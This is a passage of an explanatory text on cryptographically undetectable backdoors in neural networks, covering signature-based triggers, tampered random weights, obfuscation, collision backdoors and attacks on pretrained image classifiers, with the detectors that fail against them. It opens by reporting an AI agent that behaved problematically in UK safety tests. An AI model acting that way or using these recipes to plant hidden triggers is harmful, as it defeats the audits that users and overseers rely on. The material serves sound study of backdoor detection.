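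The Decoder's *An AI agent went rogue during UK safety tests* (2026) reports that 10 of the 122 test runs showed problematic behaviour and that the incident caused no actual harm. One failed attack is little evidence of how often such attacks would succeed. But Demir's doubts came from the replies to his warning, not from the code, and a model that reads the discussion along with the code could be vulnerable to the same kind of pressure.

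## Backdoors that no feasible test reveals, built from digital signatures

A trained neural network consists mostly of numerical weights rather than source code that people and tools can read, so a checker often learns about it only by running it. In 2022 Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a generator can add a backdoor to any classifier that a checker cannot detect by running the classifier, however cleverly it picks the inputs. The proof assumes only that secure digital signatures exist.

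### The definitions of 2022

The definitions compare an honest training algorithm with a dishonest one. The honest algorithm, called Train, takes labelled examples and outputs a classifier h, which answers +1 or −1 to every input. For the bank, +1 means that it approves the loan. A backdoor is a pair of algorithms:

- Backdoor takes the same examples and outputs a classifier g together with a backdoor key.
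- Activate takes an input x and the key, and outputs a trigger x′ that lies within a fixed distance of x and gets the opposite answer from g.

A variant covers classifiers that output a score between −1 and +1. There, whoever holds the key also chooses which extreme the trigger produces.

The backdoor is undetectable if the classifiers that Backdoor and Train produce are computationally indistinguishable. Black-box undetectability requires this only for checkers with black-box access, while white-box undetectability requires it even for checkers with white-box access.

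Non-replicability is a separate property. It requires that people who have seen triggers be practically no better at making new ones than people who have seen none. A dishonest provider has a commercial reason to want this, because otherwise a customer who bought one altered loan application could make and sell others.

### A backdoor made from a checksum

Goldwasser and colleagues begin with a simple backdoor that lacks this property. The provider divides the numbers that make up an input into n groups and secretly picks "odd" or "even" at random for each group. The network counts the non-negative numbers in each group. If all n counts match the secret pattern, it returns the sign of one particular number in the input instead of its ordinary answer.

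To make a trigger, the provider flips the sign of one number in each group that doesn't match the pattern. If the pattern for three groups is odd, even, odd and an input has counts of 2, 2 and 3, only the first group needs a flip. If the provider also chooses the answer, it needs at most n + 1 flips in total.

With 64 groups, random tests would take centuries to trigger this backdoor, though a checker with white-box access can see it. Anyone who knows the groups can also recognize the pattern from a single trigger, because its counts are all correct. Someone who doesn't know the groups can find them by flipping numbers in a trigger. Flipping one number switches the backdoor off, and flipping a second switches it back on only if both are in the same group.

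*Interactive Simulations of Backdoors in Neural Networks* (Bajcsy and Bros, 2024) presents a web page where visitors can plant a backdoor like this in a small network that labels points as blue or orange. The checksum adds up the character codes of a number's digits and keeps the remainder after division by 256. If the remainder for the number entering a node equals a secret value, the node flips the sign of its output. In one example, changing a point's x-coordinate from −0.28759967672 to −0.28759969390 switched the network's label from blue to orange.

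The checksum has only 256 possible remainders, so ordinary inputs soon match the secret value by chance. In a simpler demonstration on the same page, 13 of the test points matched it and got the wrong label, an error that an accuracy test might well detect. A longer checksum would fix this, but it would not solve the problem of copying.

### How a digital signature works

A digital signature lets anyone confirm who wrote a message without being able to sign in that person's name. Software companies sign their updates so that computers can refuse forged ones. A signature scheme has three algorithms. The first generates a secret signing key and a public verification key. The second uses the signing key to compute a signature for a message. The third uses the verification key to accept or reject a signature for a given message.

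A scheme that Leslie Lamport devised in the 1970s shows how this is possible. It uses a one-way function f, which is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. To be able to sign a single bit, Alice picks two random numbers, a and b, keeps them secret, and publishes f(a) and f(b). She reveals a to sign a 0, or b to sign a 1. Anyone can check the signature by applying f to the number she reveals and comparing the result with the published value. If she has signed a 0, a forger who wants to change it to a 1 has to find a number that f turns into f(b), which means reversing f.

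To sign a longer message, Alice condenses it to 256 bits with a public function, then signs each bit with its own pair of numbers. If each number is 256 bits long, the signature is 65,536 bits long. She can use each set of pairs only once, because a second signature would reveal more of her secret numbers. Modern schemes can sign any practical number of messages with one key, and their signatures are much shorter. For example, the widely used scheme Ed25519 produces 512-bit signatures.

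The backdoor needs a strongly unforgeable signature scheme. A forger receives the verification key and may request signatures on any messages. It succeeds if it then produces a valid message-signature pair that it did not receive. The scheme is strongly unforgeable if every feasible forger has only a negligible probability of success. Such schemes exist if one-way functions do, and *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) describes the existence of one-way functions as the minimal cryptographic assumption.

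### A signature that approves the loan

The provider can start from any finished classifier h and needs neither its training data nor any change to its weights. It treats each input as three parts, (w, y, σ). The part σ has room for a signature, y is a single bit, and w is everything else. The provider generates a pair of keys, builds the verification key into the new classifier g, and keeps the signing key as the backdoor key. A signature verifier then runs beside h and can override it:

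g(w, y, σ) = (−1)^y if σ is a valid signature of (w, y), and h(w, y, σ) otherwise.

A signed input with y = 0 therefore gets +1, and one with y = 1 gets −1.

The last digits of the requested loan amount are too few to hold a 512-bit signature, so suppose the application includes a scanned payslip whose pixels have brightness values from 0 to 255. The provider reserves the last binary digit of 513 pixels, 512 for σ and one for y.

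1. A customer whom the bank would refuse sends the application to the provider.
2. The provider sets y to 0 and signs the whole application apart from the 512 bits reserved for σ.
3. It writes the signature into those bits. About half of them already have the right value, so some 256 pixels become lighter or darker by a single step.
4. The customer submits the altered application. The verifier accepts the signature, and the classifier approves the loan whatever the customer's income.

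The signature covers the name and the amount, so the customer can't give it to a friend or reuse it to ask for more money later. This also makes the trigger fragile. If the bank compresses the scan or corrects a misspelt street, the signature becomes invalid and h gives its usual output. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that error-correcting codes, which can recover damaged data, would let a trigger survive small changes, including random noise that a bank adds as a defence.

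### Why testing cannot find a trigger

The proof shows that any successful checker could be used to forge signatures. The classifiers g and h differ only on inputs that contain a valid signature. Suppose a checker without the signing key could feasibly find such an input. A forger could then build g, which takes only h and the public verification key, and let the checker test it. The forger would run the verification algorithm on every input the checker tries and keep the first one that passes. That input would contain a forged signature, which is infeasible to produce if the signature scheme is secure.

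Let p be the probability that the checker ever tries an input with a valid signature. Until it does, it receives exactly the answers that h would give. The probability that it declares g flawed therefore differs by at most p from the probability that it declares h flawed, and p is negligible.

The argument also covers a checker that chooses each input based on all the earlier answers, and even one that has a clean copy of h for comparison. Comparing the answers of g and h would not reveal the backdoor in any feasible time, whereas comparing two copies of the source code exposed the 2003 attack on Linux within a day.

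Accuracy on ordinary applications also stays practically the same, because they rarely contain valid signatures. If they often did, a forger could get a valid signature just by collecting applications.

The theorem is about what happens as signatures get longer, but for a particular scheme we can estimate how much computation a forgery would take. The best known way to forge an Ed25519 signature takes roughly 2^128 steps on an ordinary computer, or about ten trillion years at a billion billion steps a second. A large quantum computer could do it much faster, and newer schemes such as Dilithium are designed to withstand such machines.

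### Why old triggers don't help to make new ones

To define non-replicability exactly, Goldwasser and colleagues compare two attackers. One has the classifier g and can request triggers for inputs of its choice, while the other has only g. Each tries to produce an input and a nearby altered version that g classifies differently. The backdoor is non-replicable if, for every attacker with triggers, some attacker without them succeeds practically as often. The attacker with triggers may not submit one it received as the altered input, since it could otherwise pair an old trigger with another nearby input and count that as a new success.

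The definition doesn't require that both attackers fail, because most classifiers have adversarial examples. These are inputs that someone has changed slightly, without any key, so that the classifier gets them wrong. Bogdanov and colleagues object that the 2022 paper never analyses whether outsiders can find adversarial examples as strong as the triggers, which makes it hard to say how much power the key adds. The key's advantage is clearest if the original classifier has no adversarial examples, because every input to g then has a trigger that nobody can find without the key.

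The proof again uses strong unforgeability. A request for a trigger is a request for a signature on a chosen message, and such requests don't help a forger produce a new valid message-signature pair. So anything new that the attacker with triggers finds must be an ordinary adversarial example. The attacker without triggers can find it too, by replacing the verification key in g with its own, making any number of triggers for this altered copy, and applying the first attacker's method to them. An adversarial example found this way contains no valid signature, so it also works on the original g.

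A customer with a hundred approved applications is thus no closer to making another, and neither is a bank that wants triggers for its own tests. But the bank can use an old trigger to show that the backdoor exists. Suppose a borrower defaults and the bank reruns the approved application with one pixel changed. If the approval turns into a refusal, and the same happens for almost any other pixel, the classifier is clearly responding to something besides the borrower's finances. Black-box undetectability applies only to checkers that have no triggers, so a bank that keeps suspicious applications has a chance to detect the backdoor that it lacked when it tested the model before use.

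### What a reader of the network sees

The signature backdoor is not white-box undetectable, because the construction does not hide the verifier. A checker who examines the network may find a block of computation with no apparent connection to loans.

The verifier can be a neural network. A threshold unit outputs 1 if the weighted sum of its inputs reaches a set value, and 0 otherwise. With two inputs, weights of 1 and a threshold of 2, it computes "and". Such units can together carry out any verification algorithm, but a long algorithm would need a conspicuously deep network. Goldwasser and colleagues avoid this by including the intermediate steps of the verification in the signature. The network then checks all the steps in parallel and confirms that every one is correct.

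They also designed a verifier that looks more like a trained network. It uses a signature scheme whose security depends on the difficulty of finding short vectors in a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. A signature σ of a message m is valid if both are lists of bits that satisfy a set of equations

m · A_i · σ = y_i (mod q)

where the matrices A_i and the numbers y_i are part of the verification key. Four layers are enough to check them:

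1. The first layer multiplies every bit of m by every bit of σ.
2. The second combines these products with weights taken from the matrices, subtracts y_i, and applies the function sin(πz/q) to each result z. This is 0 exactly when z is a multiple of q. If q is 8, for example, z = 16 gives 0 and z = 3 gives 0.92.
3. The third tests whether each sine is close enough to 0.
4. The fourth accepts if all of them are.

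This verifier adds no depth when it sits beside a classifier with four or more layers. The researchers think such networks look more natural, but they couldn't prove that a checker would miss them. Few ordinary classifiers use sines, so a checker might start by looking for those.

A checker who finds the verifier still doesn't have a trigger. The proof about forgery holds even for someone who can read all of g, because g contains only the public key, so the checker can point to a suspicious block but can't demonstrate a wrong answer.

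Hiding the block requires other methods. In *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, Kalavasis, Sotiraki and Karbasi (2024) hide a backdoor by obfuscating the whole network, which means rewriting it to give the same answers while concealing how it computes them. According to *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026), this kind of obfuscation remains impractical. Goldwasser and colleagues also hid backdoors in the random weights of certain simple networks, but anyone who compares a single triggered input with the original can recover the key. They left open whether a natural training method allows a backdoor that is both non-replicable and white-box undetectable.

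### What survives further training

A bank might train the classifier further on its own data to try to damage a backdoor it can't see. The usual method, gradient descent, calculates how a slight change in each weight would affect the loss, a measure of the network's errors, and then adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the loss. If slight changes to a weight don't affect the loss, gradient descent leaves that weight unchanged.

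Most natural versions of the signature verifier survive gradient descent on the bank's data. Those data contain no valid signatures, so the verifier never activates. If its final unit outputs 0 whenever its input total is below some threshold, a small change to any of the verifier's weights leaves the output at 0. Gradient descent therefore doesn't alter the verifier, while the classifier beside it learns normally.

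Goldwasser and colleagues go further and prove that any network can be made immune. For every network N there is a network N′ with one extra layer and roughly three times the size, which gives the same answers and which gradient descent never changes, whatever the loss. N′ consists of three copies of N and a final unit that outputs 1 if

v₁ + v₂ + v₃ ≥ 3/2

where v₁, v₂ and v₃ are the copies' answers, each 0 or 1. Changing one weight in one copy can affect only that copy's answer, and the other two outvote it. The final unit has room for error as well. The copies agree unless someone has altered them, so the sum is 0 or 3, and the threshold could be anywhere in between. No single small change affects the output, so the gradient is zero.

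The proof depends on answers that are exactly 0 or 1, as threshold units produce. Most modern networks use other kinds of units, because a threshold unit's output stays constant and then jumps, which makes gradient descent of little use for training. The proof also covers only changes to one weight at a time. That is enough for a gradient, but adding noise to all the weights or deleting many of them could damage two copies at once. "Whatever the loss" includes only losses calculated from the network's answers alone. Many training programs also penalise large weights, and that penalty has its own gradient.

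An immune network would also look odd to a bank that tried to train it, because the network would learn nothing from any data. The ordinary signature backdoor is less conspicuous during training because only the verifier stays fixed.

### Working versions and benign uses

Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra (2025), in *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks*, built the signature backdoor for image classifiers. They left the standard network ResNet-18 unchanged and ran the verifier as separate code. An attacker hides a message and its signature in the last binary digits of pixels at fixed positions. The code extracts both from each image, and if the signature is valid, it replaces the network's answer with a wrong one.

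They tested it on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures in ten categories, and on ImageNet, which has larger photographs in a thousand categories. The table gives the share of images that the model classified correctly. In the "misplaced" column, the images contain the message and signature in the wrong positions.

| Images | Signature scheme | Misplaced signature | Valid signature |
|---|---|---|---|
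| CIFAR-10 | Ed25519 | 92.29% | 0.80% |
| ImageNet | Ed25519 | 80.11% | 1.03% |
| ImageNet | Dilithium2 | 80.11% | 1.03% |

The clean network scored 92.26% on CIFAR-10 and 80.11% on ImageNet, so the backdoor makes practically no difference until someone uses it. Dilithium2 signatures have over 19,000 bits, too many to fit in a CIFAR-10 picture, which has only 3,072 colour values.

The theorem doesn't rule out detecting the backdoor by timing the classifier, because black-box undetectability is defined only in terms of the classifier's answers. Extracting and checking a Dilithium2 signature took up to 25.8 times as long as classifying the image. The code has to look for a signature in every image, so ordinary images should be slow as well. A real checker could measure this, and a half-second delay is what exposed the xz backdoor. Ngo and colleagues expect that better methods of hiding and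 extracting the data would reduce this time.

Their version also appears to lose non-replicability, although they claim it. The signed message contains a text chosen by the attacker and the image's correct label, but not the rest of the image. Anyone who obtains one trigger could therefore copy its message and signature into another picture, and the verifier would accept them. This copying fails in the 2022 construction because the signature covers everything else in the input.

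Ngo and colleagues also used signatures to protect a model's owner:

- To mark ownership, they assigned arbitrary labels to 100 images of handwritten digits. With valid signatures, the model returned all the assigned labels. Without them, it matched 14% on the CIFAR-10 model and none on the ImageNet model.
- To restrict access, they made the model scramble its answers unless the user supplied the right secret key. Accuracy without the key fell to 9.91% on CIFAR-10 and 0.09% on ImageNet, about what guessing would achieve.
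- To trace leaks, they simulated 100 users and gave each user's copy its own labels for the same 100 images. Each copy matched its own labels perfectly and never matched more than 23% of another user's.

The ownership mark survives further training because it is separate from the network's weights. But it is lost if a thief trains a new model on the old one's answers, and a thief who has the files could delete the verifier. Bogdanov and colleagues propose a similar use for a different backdoor, which is in the weights and whose key would prove who trained the model.

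An owner who can sign any image can usually make the marked model misclassify that image, so this kind of ownership mark is also a backdoor. If a bank finds a signature verifier in its loan classifier, the provider can say the verifier was only there to prove ownership.

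## Backdoors that stay hidden when every weight is visible

A checker who reads a network's weights can find a signature verifier, because an honest network has no such part. To avoid detection, a generator has to put the backdoor in weights that every honest network of the same type also has. Goldwasser and colleagues put it in weights that are supposed to be random, because a checker has no correct values to compare them with.

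### A network with a random first layer

In 2007 Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht introduced a simple way to train a network with one hidden layer. The trainer picks the first layer's weights at random, never changes them, and trains only the output weights. For an input x, which is a list of d numbers, the classifier is

h(x) = sign[w₁φ₁(x) + … + w_mφ_m(x)], where φᵢ(x) = cos(2π(⟨gᵢ, x⟩ + bᵢ))

Each φᵢ is a random Fourier feature. To compute ⟨gᵢ, x⟩, the network multiplies matching entries of gᵢ and x and adds up the results. The trainer draws every entry of gᵢ from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and draws bᵢ uniformly from the range 0 to 1. Training then only has to find weights w₁ to w_m that give most examples the right sign.

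### A key that flips every feature

A dishonest provider can run this algorithm on the bank's data and tamper only with the random numbers. It first picks a secret list of d numbers, s, as the backdoor key. It then draws each gᵢ so that ⟨gᵢ, s⟩ is very close to a whole number plus a half, such as −1.5, 0.5 or 7.5. The provider adds s to an input to turn it into a trigger.

Adding s moves the angle inside each cosine by a whole number of turns plus half a turn. Whole turns make no difference, and half a turn reverses the sign:

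cos(2π(⟨gᵢ, x + s⟩ + bᵢ)) ≈ −cos(2π(⟨gᵢ, x⟩ + bᵢ))

Suppose ⟨gᵢ, x⟩ + bᵢ is 0.1, so the feature is cos(36°), or 0.81. If ⟨gᵢ, s⟩ is 3.5, adding s to x changes the feature to cos(216°), or −0.81. Every feature changes sign this way, so the whole sum does too, whatever the output weights are, and a refusal becomes an approval. The flip is slightly inexact, so Goldwasser and colleagues assume that the sum is never extremely close to zero.

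The key can leave most of the input unchanged. For an input of 10,000 numbers, the provider could use a key with 100 non-zero entries and a length (the square root of the sum of the squared entries) of 20, so a typical non-zero entry would have a size of about 2.

Anyone who knows s can see the tampering. Honest values of ⟨gᵢ, s⟩ would spread smoothly around 0 with a standard deviation of 20, while the tampered values cluster halfway between whole numbers. The tampered vectors lie in thin parallel layers, which is why cryptographers call this distribution "Gaussian pancakes". Along almost any other direction, their values look like an ordinary bell curve. Spectral methods, which search for directions with unusual variance, don't help either, because the layers hardly change the variance along s.

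### Why a detector would solve a lattice problem

The proof that no feasible checker can find the layers relies on a problem called Continuous Learning With Errors (CLWE). A solver receives many pairs (y, z), where y is a list of normal random numbers and z lies between 0 and 1. Either every z is random, or every z is the fractional part of ⟨y, s⟩ plus a little noise, for some secret s. The solver has to say which. Anyone with a working backdoor detector could do this in three steps:

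1. Keep only the pairs in which z is close to 1/2. If z depends on the secret, each remaining y has a product with s close to a whole number plus a half, exactly like a tampered feature. If z is random, each remaining y is an ordinary random list, like an honest feature.
2. Use the remaining lists as g₁ to g_m and train the output weights on any data.
3. Give the finished classifier to the detector. Its verdict reveals which kind of pairs the solver received.

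Joan Bruna and others proved in 2021 that an efficient solver for CLWE could find approximately shortest vectors in any lattice. Cryptographers have studied such problems for decades and now base encryption and signatures on them, partly because they expect these problems to withstand quantum computers. A bank that could reliably detect this backdoor would therefore have made a major breakthrough in cryptanalysis.

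The proof still holds if the provider hands over the training data and all the random numbers it used. So a bank that makes the provider prove it ran the right algorithm on the right data can still receive a backdoored model, unless the provider must also prove where the random numbers came from.

The construction also makes it harder to certify that a classifier is robust, meaning that no small change to an input alters the answer. The provider can train the output weights by any method, including one designed for robustness. If an ideal method produced classifiers with no adversarial examples, a backdoored version would still have one for every input, and no feasible test could tell the two apart. A general certificate would therefore have to depend on how the provider made the network, not just on the finished weights.

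### The version for ReLU networks

Goldwasser and colleagues built a similar backdoor with rectified linear units (ReLUs), which are far more common than cosines. A ReLU outputs its input if the input is positive and 0 otherwise. The network averages the features max(0, ⟨gᵢ, x⟩) and outputs yes if the average exceeds a threshold. The dishonest provider draws each gᵢ with slightly too much variance along one secret direction ν, which has only a few non-zero entries. Adding a multiple of ν to an input makes the features vary more. Since a ReLU replaces negative values with 0, more variation raises the average, which can turn a no into a yes but not the reverse.

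Finding such a direction is called sparse principal component analysis, or sparse PCA. It is presumed to be hard because the planted clique problem is presumed to be hard. In that problem, any two of n people know each other with probability 1/2, except that somebody has secretly introduced all the members of one group to each other. If the group is much smaller than √n, nobody knows an efficient way to detect it. Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026) note in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* that the guarantee is weaker than usual in cryptography, because a checker's advantage shrinks towards zero but need not be negligible.

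The key also gives its holder little extra power here. If x has length 1, the average feature is about 0.40. If the variance along ν is 2 instead of 1 and the holder adds 2ν to x, the average rises to about 1.20, compared with 0.89 in an honest network. But an outsider who adds a random vector of length 3 gets an average of about 1.26 in either network, because longer inputs give larger features.

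### What the 2022 constructions can't do

Both backdoors need a first layer that stays random, whereas most modern networks have many layers, all of which are trained. Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether a backdoor like this could survive later training that also changed the first layer.

Nor is either backdoor non-replicable, because subtracting an original input from its triggered version reveals the key.

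A later objection is more damaging. The 2022 paper argued that the key makes much smaller changes than ordinary adversarial examples do. But Bogdanov and colleagues, who credit Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn, report that an outsider can efficiently produce stronger adversarial examples for the cosine network than the key holder can. The formula suggests why. Changing a single number in the input by 1 shifts the angle in each cosine by a different random amount, typically around a full turn. The new sum should then be nearly unrelated to the old one, with a roughly even chance of having the opposite sign. An outsider who tries a few such changes will probably flip the answer, whereas the key in the example above changes 100 numbers by about 2 each.

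The objection does not affect the proof of undetectability. It undermines the idea that the provider gains anything worth hiding, since a network this easy to fool is unsafe even without a backdoor.

### Hiding a backdoor by obfuscation

Another approach is to hide a backdoor that would otherwise be visible in the network, such as a signature verifier, by obfuscating the whole network. Indistinguishability obfuscation guarantees only that if two programs of the same size produce the same output on every input, no feasible algorithm can tell which of them an obfuscated version came from.

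This doesn't immediately hide a backdoor, because a backdoored network and an honest one disagree on triggers. Goldwasser and colleagues doubted for this reason that obfuscation alone would be enough. Kalavasis and colleagues nevertheless used it in 2024 to plant backdoors that are undetectable even to a checker who sees every weight. The standard cryptographic way to bridge the gap is a pseudorandom generator, a public function that expands a short random seed into a longer string that looks random:

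1. Start with an honest program, and add a check that overrides the answer if part of the input is a seed that expands to a certain string r. Choose r completely at random. With 128-bit seeds and 256-bit strings, the chance that any seed at all expands to r is at most 2^-128. The check is therefore almost certainly dead code, the two programs agree on every input, and obfuscation makes them indistinguishable.
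2. Replace r with the expansion of a secret seed. If the generator is secure, nobody can feasibly notice this change either. But the check now works, and the seed is a backdoor key.

Neither step is detectable, so the obfuscated backdoored program is indistinguishable from the obfuscated honest one.

According to Eggen and colleagues, the 2024 construction converts a neural network into a circuit of logic gates, adds the backdoor, and converts the result back into a network. It applies to a broad class of networks and to language models, but nobody has demonstrated it on a realistic model. Indistinguishability obfuscation probably exists, given well-studied assumptions, but known methods are far too slow for practical use.

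Bogdanov and colleagues further object that the honest networks in the comparison must also be obfuscated. A provider might say it obfuscates everything to protect trade secrets, but the bank could refuse obfuscated networks, and the theorem would then no longer protect the provider.

### Inputs that collide

The 2026 construction by Bogdanov and colleagues needs no obfuscation, allows many layers, and hides the backdoor even from a checker with unlimited computing power. In exchange, the key holder gets a different kind of control from that of earlier triggers, which reverse the output with a small change to the input. The key holder can instead change an input substantially while barely changing the output. Two different inputs with almost the same output are called colliding inputs.

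The network has to meet three constraints:

- The first layer multiplies the input by a fixed random matrix A with m rows and n columns, where m is much smaller than n. This compresses n numbers into m while roughly preserving the distances between typical inputs, and it is a standard technique.
- The remaining layers may neither stretch nor shrink any distance too much. Any collision in the network must therefore come from the first layer, which the proof depends on. These layers can't compress the data further, and this rules out an ordinary classifier that ends in ten outputs.
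- Inputs consist of whole numbers from a limited range, as in digital images. Without this constraint, anyone could find a perfect collision by school algebra, since m equations in more than m unknowns always have a non-zero solution if fractions are allowed.

The provider changes only how it produces A. It picks a random list z of n entries, each +1 or −1, as the key. For each row of A, it draws n ordinary random numbers and then shifts them all slightly so that the row's product with z is almost zero. For example, if the row is 0.8, −0.5, 1.1 and 0.2 and z is +1, −1, −1 and +1, the product is 0.4. Subtracting 0.1 times z gives 0.7, −0.4, 1.2 and 0.1, whose product with z is zero. The shifts are much smaller in longer rows. In a row of 10,000 entries with a typical size of 1, each entry moves by only about 0.01.

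The provider then trains the other layers as usual. For any input x, the first layer gives almost the same result for x + z as for x, because

A(x + z) = Ax + Az ≈ Ax

Multiples of z work too, so the key holder could add a strong pattern of noise to a photograph that an image-matching system wouldn't register. This could help them deceive the system, but it doesn't let them choose the answer. In the bank's case, the key holder couldn't turn any given refusal into an approval, though they might enter a larger loan and adjust the other numbers to keep the score the same. Bogdanov and colleagues leave open whether stronger control is possible. As with the 2022 constructions, one trigger and its original input are enough to reveal the key.

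They measure the strength of a backdoor by comparing the closest collision that any feasible outsider can find with the collisions the key produces. If an outsider can bring two outputs no closer than 1, say, and the key brings them within 0.001, the strength is 1,000. A strength of 1 or less means that the key is useless. This measure addresses the objection to the 2022 cosine network, whose backdoor has a strength below 1. For the new backdoor, they prove a strength of at least roughly

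2^(n/m) / (D√(nm))

where D describes how unevenly the later layers stretch distances. The proof assumes that lattice problems are hard. An outsider who found a close enough collision would also have found a short list of whole numbers that A almost cancels, and finding such lists is as hard as those problems.

### Why unlimited computation barely helps

A checker with unlimited time could find z by trying all 2^n possible keys, but it still couldn't recognise a backdoored network, because honest networks also contain such collisions.

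Suppose a key counts as good if its product with every row is within κ√n of zero. For an honest random matrix, one row meets this condition with probability of about 0.8κ when κ is small, and all m rows meet it with probability (0.8κ)^m. The expected number of good keys is therefore

2^n × (0.8κ)^m

The construction sets κ to a constant times 2^(−n/m). If the constant is 2, the expected number of good keys for an honest matrix is about 1.6^m, or around 10^20 for a matrix with 100 rows. The unlimited checker will therefore find many good keys in any network, so finding one isn't evidence of tampering. The provider's only advantage is that it knows a good key, while nobody else can feasibly find one.

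A slight statistical difference remains. The dishonest procedure picks the key first and then a matrix to fit it, so a matrix with more good keys has more chances to come up. Suppose half of all honest matrices had 90 good keys and the other half had 110. The dishonest procedure would produce the first kind 45% of the time and the second kind 55%. The best possible checker would flag every matrix with 110 good keys, which would catch 55% of the backdoored networks but also flag 50% of the honest ones.

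The total variation distance is the largest possible gap between a detector's detection rate and its false alarm rate, with no limit on computation. In this example it is 5 percentage points. Most of the proof shows that the number of good keys varies little from one random matrix to another. Bogdanov and colleagues conclude that the distance is at most of order √(m/n), apart from a logarithmic factor, so it approaches zero as the first layer compresses more.

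One quick test, summing the squares of A's entries, comes close to this limit. The sum averages mn for an honest matrix and about m less for a backdoored one, because the shifts remove nearly all of each row's component along z.

### What the formulas give for one network

If the input has 10,000 numbers and the first layer compresses it to 100, the total variation distance is at most about √(100/10,000), or 0.1, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The quick test does less well because it must detect a difference of 100 in a total of about a million that varies randomly by about 1,400. At best, it flags 51.4% of backdoored networks and 48.6% of honest ones.

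Since 2^(n/m) is 2^100, or about 10^30, and √(nm) is 1,000, the guaranteed strength is about 10^27 before accounting for the later layers. Bogdanov and colleagues use leaky ReLUs, which multiply negative values by a small number instead of setting them to 0. With the common multiplier of 0.01, each later layer can reduce the guarantee by a factor of 100. Even if nothing else distorts distances, ten layers can reduce the guaranteed strength to about 10^7, and 14 can eliminate the guarantee. This is a worst-case bound, so the actual backdoor may be much stronger.

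The remaining statistical difference is tiny for one network, but it adds up over many. If a provider sold 2,000 backdoored networks of this size, each with its own key, a checker who had them all could total the squares across them. The sum would fall about three standard deviations below the honest average, which is fairly strong evidence of tampering. With a backdoor that met the usual cryptographic standard, the difference would stay negligible over any feasible number of networks. The statistical guarantee is weaker in this respect, although it holds against unlimited computation.

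### Stronger in experiments than in theory

Bogdanov and colleagues also planted keys in single random matrices with 100 columns. They then used three methods to look for a competing key without knowing the planted one. The table compares the length of Az with 2^(n/m), the main factor in the theorem. A shorter Az means a closer collision.

| Rows | Planted key | Best key found by the three methods | 2^(n/m) |
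|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.6 × 10^-10 | 0.03 | 1,024 |
| 20 | 2.6 × 10^-10 | 0.09 | 32 |
| 30 | 3.3 × 10^-10 | 0.13 | 10 |

The planted key is hundreds of millions of times better in every case. This advantage is far larger than the theorem would allow because the researchers made the products with z much closer to zero than it permits. An honest matrix with ten rows would contain fewer than 10^-60 keys this good on average, so a checker with unlimited time who found one would know that somebody had planted it. These very strong backdoors are therefore statistically detectable. Bogdanov and colleagues think that checkers with a feasible amount of computing time may still be unable to detect them, but they haven't proved it.

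The researchers' evidence for this is limited. A standard test of whether numbers follow a bell curve found nothing unusual in any row of a backdoored matrix, but the checker could try many other tests. The lattice algorithm LLL recovers the planted key if the products are close enough to zero. The researchers could map where LLL fails, but only for matrices with up to 50 columns.

They also built a complete network for Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grey pictures of clothes. The network turns each picture into a list of numbers, so that similar items get similar lists. A simple classifier using these lists was right about 89% of the time, compared with at most 84% for purely linear models. A network can therefore meet the three constraints and still be useful. In one example, the researchers added a magnified version of the key to a picture of an ankle boot. The altered picture's list was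 much closer to the original's than the list for another ankle boot was.

But this network compresses 784 numbers only to 256. By the same rough formulas, the guaranteed strength is far below 1 and the bound on the total variation distance is above 0.5, so the theorem guarantees almost nothing for this network. The researchers left the exact distance for realistic sizes to future work.

### Pre-trained image classifiers

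Most people who download a classifier get a deep network with trained weights, not a random first layer. Two papers from May 2026 try to extend the ReLU construction to such networks. It is hard to decide what to compare a backdoored network with, because nobody can write down the distribution of honestly trained weights, whereas the distribution of random weights is known.

*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* gets around this by adding noise. The attacker takes a finished classifier and designs a faint pattern that will serve as the trigger when added to an image. The attacker then alters some weights along a secret sparse direction in each of the fully connected layers at the end of the network. These alterations pass the trigger's signal from layer to layer until it produces the attacker's chosen answer. Finally, the attacker adds normally distributed noise to the altered weights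 to hide the alterations.

The proof compares this network with a clean one with similar noise added, and shows that telling them apart is at least as hard as sparse PCA. If the original classifier is confident enough, the noise alone doesn't change any of its answers, so the noisy clean network is harmless. A detector that never rejects a harmless network would therefore have to accept the backdoored one too.

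Eggen and colleagues object that ordinary training would not produce the noisy reference network. The proof doesn't rule out detecting the noise itself. A bank willing to turn away some harmless networks could reject any network whose weights look unnaturally noisy. If the original classifier is public, the bank could also compare the two files and see that someone had changed the weights.

The attack works in practice. The researchers tested three network designs on three sets of images: CIFAR-10, house numbers and traffic signs. On CIFAR-10, the trigger produced the chosen answer in 93.5% to 99.6% of cases, depending on the design. Accuracy on ordinary images fell by between 1.5 and about 8 percentage points. A bank that knew how well such a network normally performs might notice a drop of about 8 points.

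The detectors Neural Cleanse, FeatureRE and UNICORN all try to reconstruct a trigger from the network. In tests, their detection rate exceeded their false-alarm rate by an average of 12 percentage points, which is little better than guessing. Further training on clean data weakened the backdoor in some cases but not reliably.

Eggen and colleagues avoid the added noise but give up the proof. They insert an extra layer just before the output, train the network normally, and record that layer's activity for two kinds of image, such as cats and dogs. They then use a simple statistical model to find the direction that best separates the two. They keep only the largest entries of that direction, amplify the layer's weights along it, and merge the layer into the output layer so that the network has its usual shape. The trigger is an image pattern optimised to push the network's activity along the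 amplified direction, so that the network mistakes a cat for a dog.

The method produced high success rates with little loss of accuracy on two common designs, for both natural photographs and biomedical images. The researchers tried five defences:

- removing units that are inactive on clean images and then retraining the network
- limiting the size of the weights
- adding noise to the weights
- reconstructing the trigger with Neural Cleanse
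- reconstructing it with another method, SmoothInv

None of them disabled the backdoor without making the network useless.

Eggen and colleagues conjecture that the backdoor is undetectable but have not proved it. To detect it, a checker would have to tell honestly trained weights from altered ones without knowing the distribution of either, which they believe is infeasible. They consider only checkers who have no clean version of the network for comparison. The backdoor survived five defences, but this is little evidence that it would survive one designed against this attack.

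Eggen and colleagues also argue that every trained network already contains directions like this, so an attacker only has to find one. If so, an outsider with the weights and some images of both kinds could probably find a similar direction and design a trigger for it. The amplification may make the attacker's trigger work better, but without comparing the two triggers, we can't tell how much of its success depends on the secret key and how much on weaknesses the network already had.

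## Conditions under which a backdoor can be detected

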